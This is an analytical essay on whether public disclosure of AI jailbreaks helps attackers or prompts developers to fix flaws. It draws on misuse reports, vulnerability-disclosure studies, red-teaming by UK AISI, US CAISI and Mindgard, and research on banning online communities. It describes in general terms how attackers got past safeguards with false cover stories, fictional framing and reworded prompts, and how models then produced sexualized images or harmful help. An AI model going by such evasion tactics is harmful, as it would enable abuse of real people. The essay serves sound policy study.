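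Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), an update published the following May, still described attackers using simple false identities and reported no breakthrough in defeating the core safeguards of leading models. Attackers put a lot of effort into getting accounts. They registered accounts automatically and pooled them so that losing one mattered less, and they took several of the tools for this from GitHub. Attackers therefore do use public material when it saves them work, but in these cases the material was software for managing accounts. By November 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group reported that attackers were increasingly moving from basic prompting to teams of AI agents.

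In its October 2025 report, *Disrupting Malicious Uses of AI*, OpenAI concluded that the people it had banned were mostly using AI to speed up methods they already knew. The next month, Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-backed group had used Claude to attack about 30 organizations and had succeeded in a few cases. The group had lied to Claude about who it was and what the work was for. Anthropic did not trace this cover story to a public forum.

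These reports miss a lot, because a company sees only its own products and catches only some of the people who misuse them. Google's May 2026 report describes criminals who had probably used AI to develop an attack on a previously unknown software flaw. Google didn't think they had used Gemini, and its report doesn't identify the model or say whether they had to jailbreak it. Companies may also prefer to publicize the attempts they stopped. None of these reports gives the most useful figure, which would be the share of banned accounts that had used a public jailbreak. A company could estimate it by comparing its logs with public collections of jailbreaks.

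Studies of criminal markets show more interest in jailbreaks. In *Malla* (2024), Lin, Cui and colleagues examined 212 malicious services built on language models and recovered 182 prompts that the services used to bypass commercial models' safeguards. The sellers included the jailbreak in the product, so customers didn't need to find one. A public forum could still help the sellers, but because they have money at stake, they have more reason than most people to write their own prompts.

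### The Boko Haram report

Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite Boko Haram's jailbreak training as a reason to fix disclosure urgently. The claim comes from *God Has Helped Us, and So Will AI* (2026), Antonia Juelich's report for the Cambridge Programme on AI Science & Policy. According to HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks*, Juelich held 57 face-to-face interviews with 27 former members in northeast Nigeria. They said both of the group's main factions had used ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and other chatbots to troubleshoot weapons, design explosives and plan attacks.

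Former members of the faction aligned with Islamic State described repeated visits from foreign trainers between 2023 and 2025. The trainers brought laptops and taught selected commanders how to prompt and jailbreak AI models. One session reportedly drew 30 to 50 people. When a model refused a request, trained users could ask the trainers for help. If they lost an account, they switched to another. Former members of the rival faction said they received training through different contacts.

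This is fairly good evidence that the training took place. The witnesses had been in the group, and members of two rival factions gave similar accounts. It is weaker evidence about what the jailbreaks achieved. Juelich relied on people's memories and didn't measure how much AI improved the group's abilities or claim that it enabled attacks that would otherwise have been impossible. One man said the group had learned from AI which chemicals would make its bombs more powerful, but an interview can't show how much of the improvement came from the chatbot.

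It is also unclear how well the findings apply to current models. Small Wars Journal's *Is AI Moving From Propaganda to Operations in Terrorist Organizations?* (2026) dates the interviews mostly to 2023 and 2024, while the Washington Examiner's *How Boko Haram adopted artificial intelligence* (2026), which includes an interview with Juelich, dates them to 2025 and 2026. Either way, some of the events happened when safeguards were much weaker, and Juelich didn't test whether the same methods would work now.

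The knowledge reached the camps through personal contacts, along the same routes that had carried weapons and drone skills. None of these accounts mentions Reddit, Discord or any other public forum, though the trainers may have learned from one. Other jihadists are also interested in jailbreaks. Moustafa Ayad of the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which studies extremism, described a "dedicated set attempting to jailbreak AI" in the Inquirer's *Could AI help al-Qaeda and other groups plan terror attacks?* But the Boko Haram case doesn't show that public posts helped, and removing such posts after the trainers had learned the methods wouldn't have stopped the lessons.

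### Sexual deepfakes

The link between sharing and harm is much clearer for sexual images. In January 2024, AI-generated sexual images of the singer Taylor Swift spread across X, where one post got more than 45 million views before the site removed it. The news site 404 Media traced them to a Telegram group where people made sexual pictures of women without their consent. Members recommended Microsoft's free image generator, Designer, and shared advice on getting past its filters. Graphika, a company that studies online networks, traced the images to 4chan, where users had made a game of defeating the filters on several image generators.

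Microsoft changed Designer after the images spread. WIRED found similar trading in r/ChatGPTJailbreak shortly before Reddit banned it.

The image itself was the harm, and anyone who could paste text could produce one. Users could see at once whether a prompt had worked, so a group could easily improve its prompts together. A prompt that worked on a photograph of one woman might also work on photographs of many other women.

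People who want such images have other ways to get them. In *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025), Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt counted nearly 35,000 downloadable models adapted to depict particular individuals. Almost all of the models depicted women, and together they had about 15 million downloads. Around the start of 2026, users of X got Grok to undress people in photographs just by asking, so a ban on sharing jailbreaks would not have stopped them. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok produced about three million sexualized images in 11 days.

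Shared prompts can still do harm even though these alternatives exist. Running an adapted model takes some technical knowledge and a suitable computer or a paid service. The Telegram group could have used such models but chose a free product from Microsoft. Some people who would copy a prompt into a familiar website would never install an image model, and removing the prompt might be enough to stop them.

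### What attackers could use instead

An attacker who can't find a jailbreak can use an open-weight model, since anyone can alter one to remove its refusals. Hackers already use open models. In June 2025, Google Threat Intelligence Group identified malware that a Russian government-backed group had used against Ukraine. The malware used an open model from Alibaba to write commands for finding and copying documents. In 2026, Lawfare judged that open models were improving quickly and helping expert attackers work faster, but couldn't run whole campaigns.

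People without that expertise can pay for an AI service that has no restrictions. In August 2026 the security company Sophos found one called Luciferus advertised on a criminal forum. *Uncensored AI sold on hacking forum* (Markovic, 2026) reports that the seller offered it as an alternative to jailbreaking ChatGPT or Claude. Subscriptions started at $35 a month in the advertisement and $22 on the service's website. Sophos asked the cheapest version for a simple program to control someone else's computer, and it supplied the code. Sophos didn't run the code, so it may not work.

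The seller claimed to have a proprietary model with 120 billion parameters. Sophos couldn't confirm this and suspected, with low confidence, that Luciferus was a version of Qwen, Alibaba's family of open models. If so, its customers don't depend on jailbreaks, so no AI company can cut them off by fixing one.

Google Threat Intelligence Group found in early 2026 that another service, Xanthorox, was running on several commercial products, including Gemini, although its seller had described it as a custom AI that ran on its own computers. Google shut down the accounts involved and concluded that criminals struggle to build their own models and prefer established ones. Criminals also trade stolen keys that let them use commercial models at somebody else's expense. In a lawsuit filed in December 2024, Microsoft accused one such group of reselling access to Microsoft's image tools, along with instructions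 for making harmful pictures.

Criminals wouldn't steal access to commercial models or look for ways past their safeguards if open models met all their needs. The availability of open models and paid services shows, at most, that removing a jailbreak from a forum leaves many attackers with a worse or more expensive option. That could matter a great deal to a bored teenager, but a fee of $22 a month won't deter someone who expects to make thousands from fraud.

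### Finding the same flaw independently

Attackers can also discover a jailbreak for themselves. In *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea?* (2005), the security engineer Eric Rescorla argued that finding and publishing software flaws makes people safer only if attackers would probably have found them anyway. If nobody else would ever have found a flaw, keeping quiet about it harms no one, while publishing it, even with a patch, exposes everyone who is slow to install the patch.

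Rescorla examined records of flaws in four operating systems to see whether reporting flaws left fewer to discover, and found little sign that it did. If a program has very many flaws, two people are unlikely to find the same one, and each repair removes little of the danger. Rescorla acknowledged that the data were poor, but thought they gave little support to the belief that looking for flaws was worth the effort.

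Later researchers measured rediscovery more directly. In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, a RAND Corporation study, Ablon and Bogart (2017) used a private collection of more than 200 attacks on software flaws. They estimated that outsiders found and published about 5.7% of the flaws in such a collection within a year. In *Taking Stock*, Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017) used about 4,300 flaws in two web browsers, the Android operating system and a widely used encryption library. They estimated that at least 15% to 20% of the flaws had a second discoverer within a year. For Android, the figure was 20% within 90 days.

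The estimates differ partly because they cover different flaws. The RAND collection contained attacks that somebody had managed to keep secret, while Herr and colleagues studied popular products that many people search for flaws, with rewards for reporting them. Both estimates probably undercount rediscovery, because an attacker who finds a flaw and quietly uses it doesn't appear in either set of records. By Rescorla's reasoning, a rate of 5.7% favors silence much more than a rate of 20% does. Both estimates are also old, and AI has made rediscovery more common since then.

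There is no comparable rate for jailbreaks, but jailbreaks have often been easy to find. *Don't Listen To Me* (2024) reports an experiment in which 92 people with varied backgrounds tried to write jailbreaks for models from 2023. They often succeeded, whether or not they knew much about language models. More recently, Barton-Cooper and Gleave mention research that found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models by combining simple public techniques.

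Attackers can use any jailbreak that works, so when a model has hundreds, a public post about one gives them little they couldn't find themselves. But fixing that one also achieves little, for the reason Rescorla gave, which weakens the case for publicizing jailbreaks so that they get fixed. Supporters of open discussion therefore can't easily claim both that attackers have plenty of other jailbreaks and that publishing this one will make the public much safer.

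A public post about a jailbreak for a well-defended model can do more damage than the same kind of post did in 2023, and a private report is also more useful. AISI's experts needed six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, and few would-be attackers have their skill. If a model has only a few jailbreaks and they're hard to find, each one is more useful to an attacker, and fixing it does more good.

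### What happened after software disclosures

Attacks on software flaws can multiply after the flaws are disclosed. In *Before We Knew It* (2012), Bilge and Dumitraș searched records from 11 million computers for flaws that attackers had used before the public knew about them, and found 18. Attackers had typically used these flaws for about ten months before disclosure, mostly against a few targets. After disclosure, attacks increased by a factor of 2 to 100,000.

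Mitra and Ransbotham (2015), however, studied 960 firms and found that full disclosure made attacks faster and more widespread but did not change their total number. The huge increases that Bilge and Dumitraș saw may therefore be partly due to public announcement itself, even when the details are withheld. If the same were true of jailbreaks, blacking out the prompt would delay misuse and limit its spread without reducing the total amount.

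Public disclosure may not help attackers with jailbreaks as it does with software flaws. Attackers can keep exploiting a software flaw for months after it is disclosed because millions of people haven't installed the patch, whereas a hosted chatbot has no patch for users to install or attackers to study. A software attack also breaks directly into the victim's computer, while a jailbreak usually produces text that the attacker still has to do something with.

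The comparison with software flaws is closer for open-weight models, because old copies stay in use, as unpatched computers do. But attackers can remove an open-weight model's refusals themselves, so a published jailbreak may help them less than a published software flaw would. It is probably most useful against a business that has built a product on an open model and left the model's safeguards in place.

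### Which attackers gain most

Skilled attackers seem to gain least from public discussion. The groups in the Google and Anthropic reports could invent their own cover stories and replace lost accounts, so a public post might save them only a few hours. An organized group can also teach its members privately, as Boko Haram reportedly did, so only one of its trainers needs to learn a technique from a forum.

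People with little skill gain most when the model's output is harmful without any further work. Sexual images of real people are the clearest example. Threatening messages may be another, though many models would write a convincing threat for someone who called it dialogue for a novel. The gain is harder to judge for fraud and simple hacking. A jailbroken model could help a beginner who can't find criminal services or doesn't trust the people who run them, but the beginner may not know how to use the code it writes.

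Weapons that could kill large numbers of people are a separate problem because one successful attack could do more harm than thousands of smaller misuses. Some of Juelich's interviewees were open to using such weapons, although they described only conventional uses of AI. An attacker may not need a publicly shared prompt even for these weapons. In February 2026, Alice, a company that tests AI systems, examined whether leading models would help a lone attacker develop weapons. GNET, a research network on extremism and technology, reported that a convincing conversation was often enough to get the models' help.

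When causing harm takes more than a conversation with a model, a public jailbreak would most help someone who has laboratory training but is bad at getting around safeguards. Such a person could check the model's answers and act on them, and might lack only the prompt. None of the misuse reports described here contains a case like this, but very few people both have the training and want to use it to cause harm, so a company could monitor its logs for years without seeing one.

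## Whether developers repair what is reported

Letting people post a jailbreak may help some attackers but still be worthwhile if the developer then fixes the flaw much sooner. Supporters of open discussion usually base this hope on the history of software, where researchers have measured how publicity affects the speed of repairs.

### What publicity did for software patches

*An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2010) studied how long companies took to patch flaws before and after the public learned of them. It combined records from CERT and SecurityFocus, the website that hosted the Bugtraq mailing list. Disclosure made a company nearly two and a half times as likely to patch a still-unpatched flaw at any given moment. If that likelihood stayed constant, a patch that would otherwise take 100 days on average would take a little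 over 40.

Companies also patched severe flaws faster than minor ones, and makers of open-source software were quicker than other companies. Companies responded more slowly to flaws that CERT had not disclosed, so an official notice may put more pressure on a company than a post by an anonymous Reddit user.

Nobody chose at random which flaws to publish in this study, so the public and private flaws may have differed in other ways. *Does public disclosure of vulnerabilities improve vendor response?* (2016), a post on the blog The Shape of Code, reanalyzed data shared by the same researchers, covering 2001 to 2003. In the raw figures, public flaws stayed unpatched longer than private ones. The post attributed this to people tending to report the most dangerous flaws privately and companies fixing those first.

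After adjusting for severity and other factors, the blog concluded that private flaws took 35% longer to patch, or 63% longer in a revised version. But it appears to have misread its results, because it treated a positive coefficient as meaning a slower patch when, in the type of statistical model it used, a positive coefficient means a faster one. The model also fitted the data poorly, so it is weak evidence either way. Arora and colleagues got consistent results from a second public dataset, so their finding is the better guide to software of that period.

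Nobody seems to have compiled a similar record for jailbreaks. It would be difficult because a company can change a hosted chatbot without announcing it, whereas a software patch has a release date. A company may also fix a jailbreak only partly, so researchers would have to decide what counts as a repair.

### How a company responds to a jailbreak

A company can retrain the model to refuse, but this takes time and can change the model's behavior in other ways. Adding a filter is usually quicker, and Anthropic added one to Claude Fable 5. A company can also close the accounts of people who use the jailbreak. That may stop them for a while, but anyone else who learns the method can still use it.

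A filter is often a smaller AI model trained on examples to recognize harmful prompts. If the company trains it on one jailbreak, the filter may learn little more than that prompt's wording, and an attacker can get past it by rewording the prompt. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) found that leading filters could stop as few as 12% of attacks of types that were not in their training data.

In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) tested whether a company could block a whole family of jailbreaks after seeing only a few examples. They used six types of attack against three models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o. For each type, they had a language model write 1,000 imitations of the observed examples, aimed at a range of harmful requests. They used these imitations, along with harmless prompts, to adapt the defenses, then tested the defenses on new attacks of the same types and on new variants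 of those types.

Retraining the filter on the imitations worked best. With one example of each attack type, it cut the success rate of new attacks by 99.6% and of altered ones by 93.6%. A simpler method, which searched prompts for telltale text patterns, also did well against the original types but lost much more of its effect on the altered versions.

The retrained filter refused only slightly more harmless requests than before. But the researchers measured this with prompts from the same collection they had used to train the filter, so it might make more mistakes with other users. They had also chosen the altered attacks in advance, whereas real attackers can study how the new filter responds and keep adjusting their prompts until one works.

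The experiment supports Barton-Cooper and Gleave's claim that jailbreaks are often fixable, but it is weaker support for posting them. The company has to learn of the jailbreak, but a single example was enough to build a good defense, and someone could send that example privately. A public thread with hundreds of versions might improve the filter further, though the company can also generate versions itself.

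Developers can also learn from what people type into chatbots. For *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024), researchers collected jailbreak tactics from records of real conversations, first by hand and then with GPT-4. They used these tactics to build WildJailbreak, the dataset that the Allen Institute for AI now shares under restricted access, and trained models on it to make them safer. The dataset also includes harmless requests that resemble jailbreaks, so that models don't learn to refuse everything with unusual wording. Outside researchers need public material for this kind of work, while a company with millions of users has its own records but still has to find the jailbreaks in them.

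More recent systems update their filters repeatedly. The filter in *AdaptiveGuard* flags prompts that look unlike anything in its training data, then learns from them. In tests on ten known types of jailbreak, it typically needed two updates to block every attack. *DARWIN* (2026) trains a filter continuously against an automated attacker that keeps developing new methods. That filter caught an average of 95.0% of unsafe prompts across nine tests, so a persistent attacker could still get past it unless the company closes the account first.

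*Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026) describes a filter used commercially by Sangfor, a Chinese security company. When a new kind of jailbreak gets through, Sangfor's staff confirm the failure and collect examples. One AI agent then writes new training data and another checks it. According to the paper, new jailbreaks vary too much for automatic detection to be reliable. Sangfor also usually learns from customers, such as a bank, about harmful topics its filter was not trained to recognize. Outside reports are therefore valuable even to a company with a largely automated repair process, but Sangfor's customers can report privately.

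### What private testing has fixed

The clearest examples of quick repair come from government testers. In July 2025, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a version of ChatGPT that can operate a computer for its user. In some circumstances, a skilled attacker could have taken over the computer systems available to the agent and impersonated the user on websites where the user had logged in. CAISI's test attack worked about half the time. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), CAISI reported the flaws immediately and OpenAI fixed them within one business day.

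That speed may not be typical of jailbreaks. CAISI had combined an attack on the AI model with conventional software flaws, which programmers can correct in code. Blocking one part of such an attack can stop the whole attack, even if the model itself remains vulnerable.

The UK's AISI spent longer on a more typical problem. Beginning in May 2025, it searched for universal jailbreaks of OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse. It tested prototypes, OpenAI strengthened them, and AISI tested them again, with meetings roughly once a week. AISI sent more than a dozen detailed reports. Some led OpenAI to change its product or how it enforced its rules, and others to retrain filters. OpenAI also tested its monitoring systems against the universal jailbreaks AISI had found.

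By the end, AISI needed sophisticated techniques to find a universal jailbreak, and its attempts set off so many warnings that an ordinary user would probably have lost their account. AISI considered the safeguards substantially stronger than when it started. NIST, the US standards agency that houses CAISI, also credited the American and British testing with concrete security improvements at OpenAI and Anthropic.

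Anthropic gave several early versions of its filters to government testers, who found flaws both before and after release. The company patched some weaknesses, improved its filters' ability to recognize disguised requests, and rebuilt its safeguards after one serious jailbreak. It was still using another universal jailbreak to improve its defenses when it described the work in September 2025.

Part of this success came from the testers' special access. OpenAI gave AISI versions of its models with some safeguards removed and turned off the system that would have banned AISI's accounts. Anthropic let testers see the scores its filters gave to their prompts. In *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*, UK AISI also credited its access to non-public tools and details of the safeguards.

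The companies give this access voluntarily. In September 2026, eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reported that AISI would receive Claude Mythos 5.1 only after Anthropic had released it to selected American organizations. AISI could still find flaws then, but too late for Anthropic to fix them before anyone used the model.

AISI attributes increases in the expert time an attack requires, such as the rise from ten minutes to more than seven hours, partly to extra layers of defense and partly to companies finding and fixing universal jailbreaks more quickly. The method behind the ten-minute attack was public before AISI's test, but publication had not led to an effective repair.

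Those two figures concern biological misuse, one of the best-defended areas. AISI found it much easier to jailbreak the same model for other harmful requests. Basic, widely available jailbreaks still worked on some recent systems, and some harmful requests needed no jailbreak. Since robustness depends mostly on a company's effort, publicity may help more by getting the company to assign staff to a neglected area than by revealing one more prompt.

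### Inviting the public to attack

In February 2025, Anthropic put a model protected by its new filters online for about a week and invited anyone to try to get answers to eight questions about chemical weapons. Four people got answers to all eight, and one of them had a universal jailbreak. The attacks took place on Anthropic's own site, so the company could examine the successful prompts without anyone publishing them.

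The challenge showed that the filters could fail, even though Anthropic's earlier tests with invited outsiders had been encouraging. It was useful partly because it was open to people Anthropic might not have thought to invite. Anthropic later wrote that public bounties bring in many varied reports, while expert teams are better at finding subtle flaws. But the company chose the questions, the timing and the system under attack, so the results may be a poor guide to flaws in its other products. A challenge also can't force the company to make repairs if the company loses interest afterwards.

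### Mindgard's reports to OpenAI

Mindgard, a British company that tests AI systems, had more trouble getting a lasting repair. On January 1, 2026, it found that ChatGPT could produce sexualized images of fictional and real people. It told OpenAI on January 28 and published its findings on February 19, according to Mindgard's *OpenAI ChatGPT Content Safety Explicit Image Bypass* (2026). OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, but Mindgard could still get objectionable images by slightly changing the prompt, according to Malwarebytes' *ChatGPT produced graphic violent images that shocked researchers* (2026).

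In May, Mindgard reported another jailbreak, which made ChatGPT produce sexualized and very violent images. Its researchers had altered a prompt that people were sharing as a joke. They received only an automated reply. They believed OpenAI had tried to block the prompt, but they got around the block easily.

After the BBC contacted OpenAI in June, the company said it had added safeguards against this type of prompt, according to the BBC's report on the Ghanaian news site MyJoyOnline. Mindgard found that further small changes still produced disturbing images. It also showed the BBC a new image made with a variation of the method that it had reported earlier and that OpenAI said it had fixed.

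The case supports part of the argument for publicity, because OpenAI did more after a journalist called than after a security company reported the flaw. But OpenAI still had not fully repaired the flaw when the BBC published its story. It was still adding protections, so the jailbreak may have become harder to use later. OpenAI acted before the story appeared, and the BBC withheld the prompt, so the prospect of bad press was enough to get a response without readers being able to reproduce the images.

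Even a complete repair by OpenAI would have protected only OpenAI's users. In July, Axios' *Grok jailbreak creates sexual, violent images* (2026) reported that Mindgard had obtained similar material from Grok with a simple prompt that did not explicitly ask for it. Grok's terms of service warn users that suggestive language may lead to responses involving sexual situations or violence. A company that expects some of this material may see less reason to change its product than one that forbids it. Malwarebytes also describes tests in which Grok produced sexualized images for 45 of 55 prompts. In another round five days later, the share fell to 29 of 43, or about two thirds.

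### Models that nobody can recall

A developer can't repair copies of an open-weight model that it has already released, so their weaknesses persist. AISI's experts broke the open-weight models they tested very quickly, about as fast as they broke poorly defended hosted systems.

Publicity can still influence what the developer does next. The developer might delay a release, or leave dangerous material out of the training data so that the model has less harmful knowledge to reveal. AISI describes early evidence that removing such material can work without much damage to harmless abilities, but it isn't clear how effective this would be in practice. A general account of the failure, without the prompt, would give the developer a reason to do either.

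Businesses that run open-weight models can still add their own filters if they see a public warning. They need enough detail to recognize the attack, and a tool that tests for it might be safer to distribute than a ready-to-paste prompt.

Open-weight models also limit how long a repair to a hosted model remains useful. In late 2025, AISI cited estimates that the best open models were four to eight months behind the best closed ones. Fixing a jailbreak can keep a new ability from attackers until an open model acquires it, which gives others time to prepare. If the company takes eight months to fix the flaw, much of that benefit may be gone.

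### Which flaws publicity gets fixed

Publicity is most likely to lead to a repair when developers run the model themselves, the failure embarrasses them or worries their customers, and a filter can recognize every version of the attack. Disturbing images from a popular chatbot easily meet the first two conditions, but Mindgard's experience suggests that the third is hard to meet. When a company can block only some versions of a jailbreak, attackers can still use a published prompt after the announced fix as a starting point for finding a version that works.

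Publishing a jailbreak prompt is hardest to defend when the developer can't fix the flaw, as with copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded, or has decided not to. A company may consider the behavior acceptable or have ignored earlier reports of the same method. Publishing another working prompt then mostly spreads the method, though evidence that the company ignored a serious flaw could still persuade customers or a government to act.

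After private reports, OpenAI fixed a flaw within a business day and Anthropic rebuilt safeguards. These repairs were at least as good as those that followed publicity. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because the reports came from government experts whom the companies had agreed to work with, and the companies chose which successes to describe. Mindgard's private reports to OpenAI achieved much less, and some companies don't accept jailbreak reports.

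## Whether banning a community ends the activity or moves it

After Reddit banned r/ChatGPTJailbreak, its members could still trade jailbreaks anywhere else that allowed it. If most of them did, the ban achieved little. Researchers call it displacement when a banned community's activity moves to another site.

No published study appears to examine what happens after a platform bans a jailbreak community, so the evidence comes from other bans. Researchers have studied hateful communities on Reddit, a harassment forum that several companies tried to take offline, websites that sell cyberattacks, and a site for sexual deepfakes. Each differs from r/ChatGPTJailbreak in ways that affect how well the findings apply to jailbreak communities.

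A ban can also succeed by one measure and fail by another. Total activity might fall while the people who remain become more extreme, or existing members might carry on while fewer newcomers find them. Keeping newcomers away would be valuable in the case of jailbreaks, because a beginner gains more from a ready-made prompt than an expert does.

### On Reddit itself

In 2015 Reddit banned several communities for harassment, including r/fatpeoplehate and the racist r/CoonTown. In *You Can't Stay Here*, Chandrasekharan, Pavalanathan and colleagues (2017) analyzed more than 100 million posts and comments, identifying words typical of the banned communities and tracking how former members' use of hate speech changed. According to Vice, more accounts than expected became inactive, and those that stayed active used far less hate speech.

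*The Aftermath of Disbanding an Online Hateful Community* (2018) also found that people used Reddit less after the ban on r/fatpeoplehate. It concludes that the ban worked partly because Reddit's staff and users backed it up with other moderation tools. Some members tried to start replacement communities on Reddit, but without success, according to Horta Ribeiro, Jhaver and colleagues (2020), in *Do Platform Migrations Compromise Content Moderation?*

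These results come from Reddit, which also banned r/ChatGPTJailbreak, but they may not apply well to jailbreak communities. Hateful posts harm people who read them, so less hate speech on Reddit means less harm there, but a jailbreak works just as well for someone who found it on Discord. Former members of r/ChatGPTJailbreak also didn't need to start a replacement, because r/ChatGPT was still open.

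### Total activity after a move

Horta Ribeiro and colleagues followed two communities that left Reddit for their own websites. Reddit banned r/Incels, a misogynistic forum for men who called themselves involuntary celibates, in November 2017. In February 2020, it stopped most members of r/The_Donald, a forum that supported Donald Trump, from posting there. The researchers collected more than six million posts from the 120 days before and after each move. Daily posts fell by about 55% for r/The_Donald and 73% for r/Incels.

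Both communities had prepared for the move. Moderators of r/The_Donald had created a backup site in 2019 and advertised it at the top of the forum. A leading member of r/Incels had discussed moving with its moderators, and members organized the move on Discord. If r/ChatGPTJailbreak got no warning, its members had less chance to agree on where to go. But jailbreakers depend on each other less than members of a political movement do, because someone with a working prompt can carry on alone.

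A community that runs its own website is harder to close. Kiwi Farms, a forum whose members harass people, had been online for about a decade when one of its targets started a campaign against it in August 2022. Cloudflare, which protected the site from attacks, dropped it on September 3, and other companies followed. Vu, Hutchings and Anderson (2023), in *No Easy Way Out*, examined 10.1 million posts made on the forum from its start to the end of 2022. The forum went completely offline twice, for about a week each time, and some of the discussion moved to Telegram. Members returned when the forum did, but there were only about half as many posts and active users as before. Activity later recovered fully, at least for a time, before the forum moved mainly to the dark web in 2023.

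Kiwi Farms could recover because its owner controlled all of its posts and could put them back online. Members of r/ChatGPTJailbreak couldn't do that, since Reddit removes a banned community's posts. Anyone who had saved the best prompts could repost them, but the discussions about which ones still worked would be harder to rebuild.

Posts are only a rough guide to harm, and Vu, Hutchings and Anderson had no data on whether the forum's targets were any safer. Research on "booters" comes closer to measuring harm. These websites charge a few dollars to knock somebody else's website or internet connection offline, and researchers can count the attacks.

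In December 2022 the FBI seized the web addresses of 48 booters, which are websites that sell denial-of-service attacks. These were about half of the booters then operating. *Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025) found that 25 of them came back under new addresses, typically within a day. Attacks worldwide fell by 20% to 40% but recovered within about six weeks. Part of the drop may have been seasonal, since attacks often decline around Christmas. In May 2023 police seized the addresses of 11 booters, nine of them for the second time. All 11 returned, and the number of attacks did not clearly change.

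Booters and jailbreak forums both let unskilled people do things they couldn't work out for themselves, and closing one supplier leaves the demand in place. Booter operators make money from their sites, so they have more reason to return than someone who shares jailbreaks for fun. But police arrested several booter operators, and a hobbyist who loses a Reddit forum has much less to fear.

The closest case in subject matter is MrDeepfakes, a large site for sexual deepfakes. It opened a week after Reddit banned r/deepfakes in 2018, and many of the subreddit's members moved there, according to *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (2026). MrDeepfakes shut down in May 2025, and its operators said a service provider had cut it off. A week earlier, the US House of Representatives had passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including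 AI-generated ones.

Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, looked for displaced activity on three other sites. They used each site's sections for ordinary pornography to estimate how the sections for fakes would have grown if nothing had happened. On one site, the section for fakes received 737 more posts a week than expected. 4chan's board for adult requests received about 3,300 more, and 86% of sampled threads there were requests for fake sexual images. On the third site, the number of AI-generated posts increased, but the number tagged as fakes or celebrities did not change significantly.

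Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro conclude that the closure and the new law moved the activity without reducing it. Some of it probably moved, but the increases look too large for displacement alone. MrDeepfakes had 48,734 posts in about seven years, or about 134 a week, although it may have been busier by the end. On the first site, the increase also began weeks before the House vote. Sexual deepfakes were becoming easier to make, which could have caused much of the growth even if MrDeepfakes had stayed open.

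Files are easier to trace than people. After CivitAI, a site for sharing image models, banned deepfakes of real people, users reportedly moved about 5,000 of the models to Hugging Face, according to *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (2025). A jailbreak prompt is even easier to move because it's only text.

### How the remaining members behave

After the moves from Reddit, daily posts per active member rose by about one in the r/The_Donald community and seven in the incel community. This was mostly because casual members had stayed behind, rather than because the bans had made people angrier and more committed. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues looked for identical usernames on the old and new sites. The people they matched had already been unusually active on Reddit, and they typically posted less after moving, by roughly 43% in one community and 31% in the other.

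Language did get worse in one of the communities. The researchers used software to rate the toxicity of posts that mentioned the groups each community was fixated on, such as Democrats or women. For r/The_Donald, the share of these posts rated toxic jumped by about 42% after the move, then slowly declined. The incel community showed no significant change.

Kiwi Farms also lost mainly casual members. About half of its most active users stayed, compared with 13% of the rest. People who joined after the disruption were more abusive than existing members for a few weeks, then settled to the same level.

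The type of community seems to matter too. *Online conspiracy communities are more resilient to deplatforming* (2023) compared r/fatpeoplehate with r/GreatAwakening, a forum for the QAnon conspiracy theory, after members of both moved to Voat, a site similar to Reddit. Both communities shrank, but r/GreatAwakening members who left Reddit completely were more active and more toxic on Voat than r/fatpeoplehate members who did the same, and kept talking to many of the same people as before.

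The share of members who want something seriously harmful would be a better measure of how dangerous a jailbreak community is than the amount of abusive language. A ban could raise that share without making anyone's behavior worse, if people who like making a chatbot swear lose interest while people who want naked pictures of their classmates keep looking.

The people who keep refining jailbreaks are also a small group, just 28 accounts in Shen and colleagues' collection. A group that size could quickly move to a Discord server, so a ban is unlikely to stop them from writing new prompts, though it may reduce the number of people who see the prompts.

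### Newcomers

There is fairly good evidence that bans keep newcomers away. After leaving Reddit, the r/The_Donald community gained about 78 fewer new members a day, a drop of around 30%. The incel community, which had been growing quickly, gained about 215 fewer a day.

Booters had the same problem. Those that returned after the first seizures got 80% to 90% less traffic, even though most of their new addresses closely resembled the old ones. Only about a quarter of visitors to the seized addresses tried more than one of them, which suggests many customers knew of only one supplier.

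An earlier episode is more like a forum ban. In October 2016 Hack Forums, then the largest hacking forum, closed its main section for booters and banned their advertisements. Sellers moved to separate Discord and Telegram channels to promote their own services, and customers no longer had a central meeting place. Booters stayed in business, but beginners had to know where to find them.

r/ChatGPTJailbreak was easy to find, since its name was roughly what a curious person would type into a search engine. A private Discord server is much harder to stumble upon. For harms that need no skill beyond pasting text, that may be the main benefit of the ban.

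### When a ban attracts attention

A ban can also draw attention to what it removes, as happened when LessWrong deleted the Roko's basilisk post. After Cloudflare dropped Kiwi Farms, worldwide searches for the forum rose sevenfold and visits to its websites doubled. The surge lasted only a few days, but the forum gained nearly 1,500 new members by the end of the year.

*How Sudden Censorship Can Increase Access to Information* (Hobbs and Roberts, 2017) describes a different way for censorship to backfire. In September 2014 China suddenly blocked Instagram, and many users installed virtual private networks (VPNs) to get around the block. The VPNs also opened other blocked sites, so people who only wanted to see their friends' photographs could now read Twitter, Facebook and Wikipedia.

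On the day of the block, the number of new Twitter accounts from mainland China jumped by more than 600%, according to a summary of the research by Lantern, which makes software for evading censorship. About 53% of active Instagram users kept using the app, so the block stopped almost half of them, even in a case known for backfiring.

People seem most likely to evade a ban when it is sudden and takes away something they already use. The Open Technology Fund points out that the same Instagram users could have installed a VPN earlier but hadn't. In an interview with Stanford CIS, Roberts said that visible censorship can draw people to banned information because it signals that the government is hiding something. Small obstacles often work better, because most internet users are impatient.

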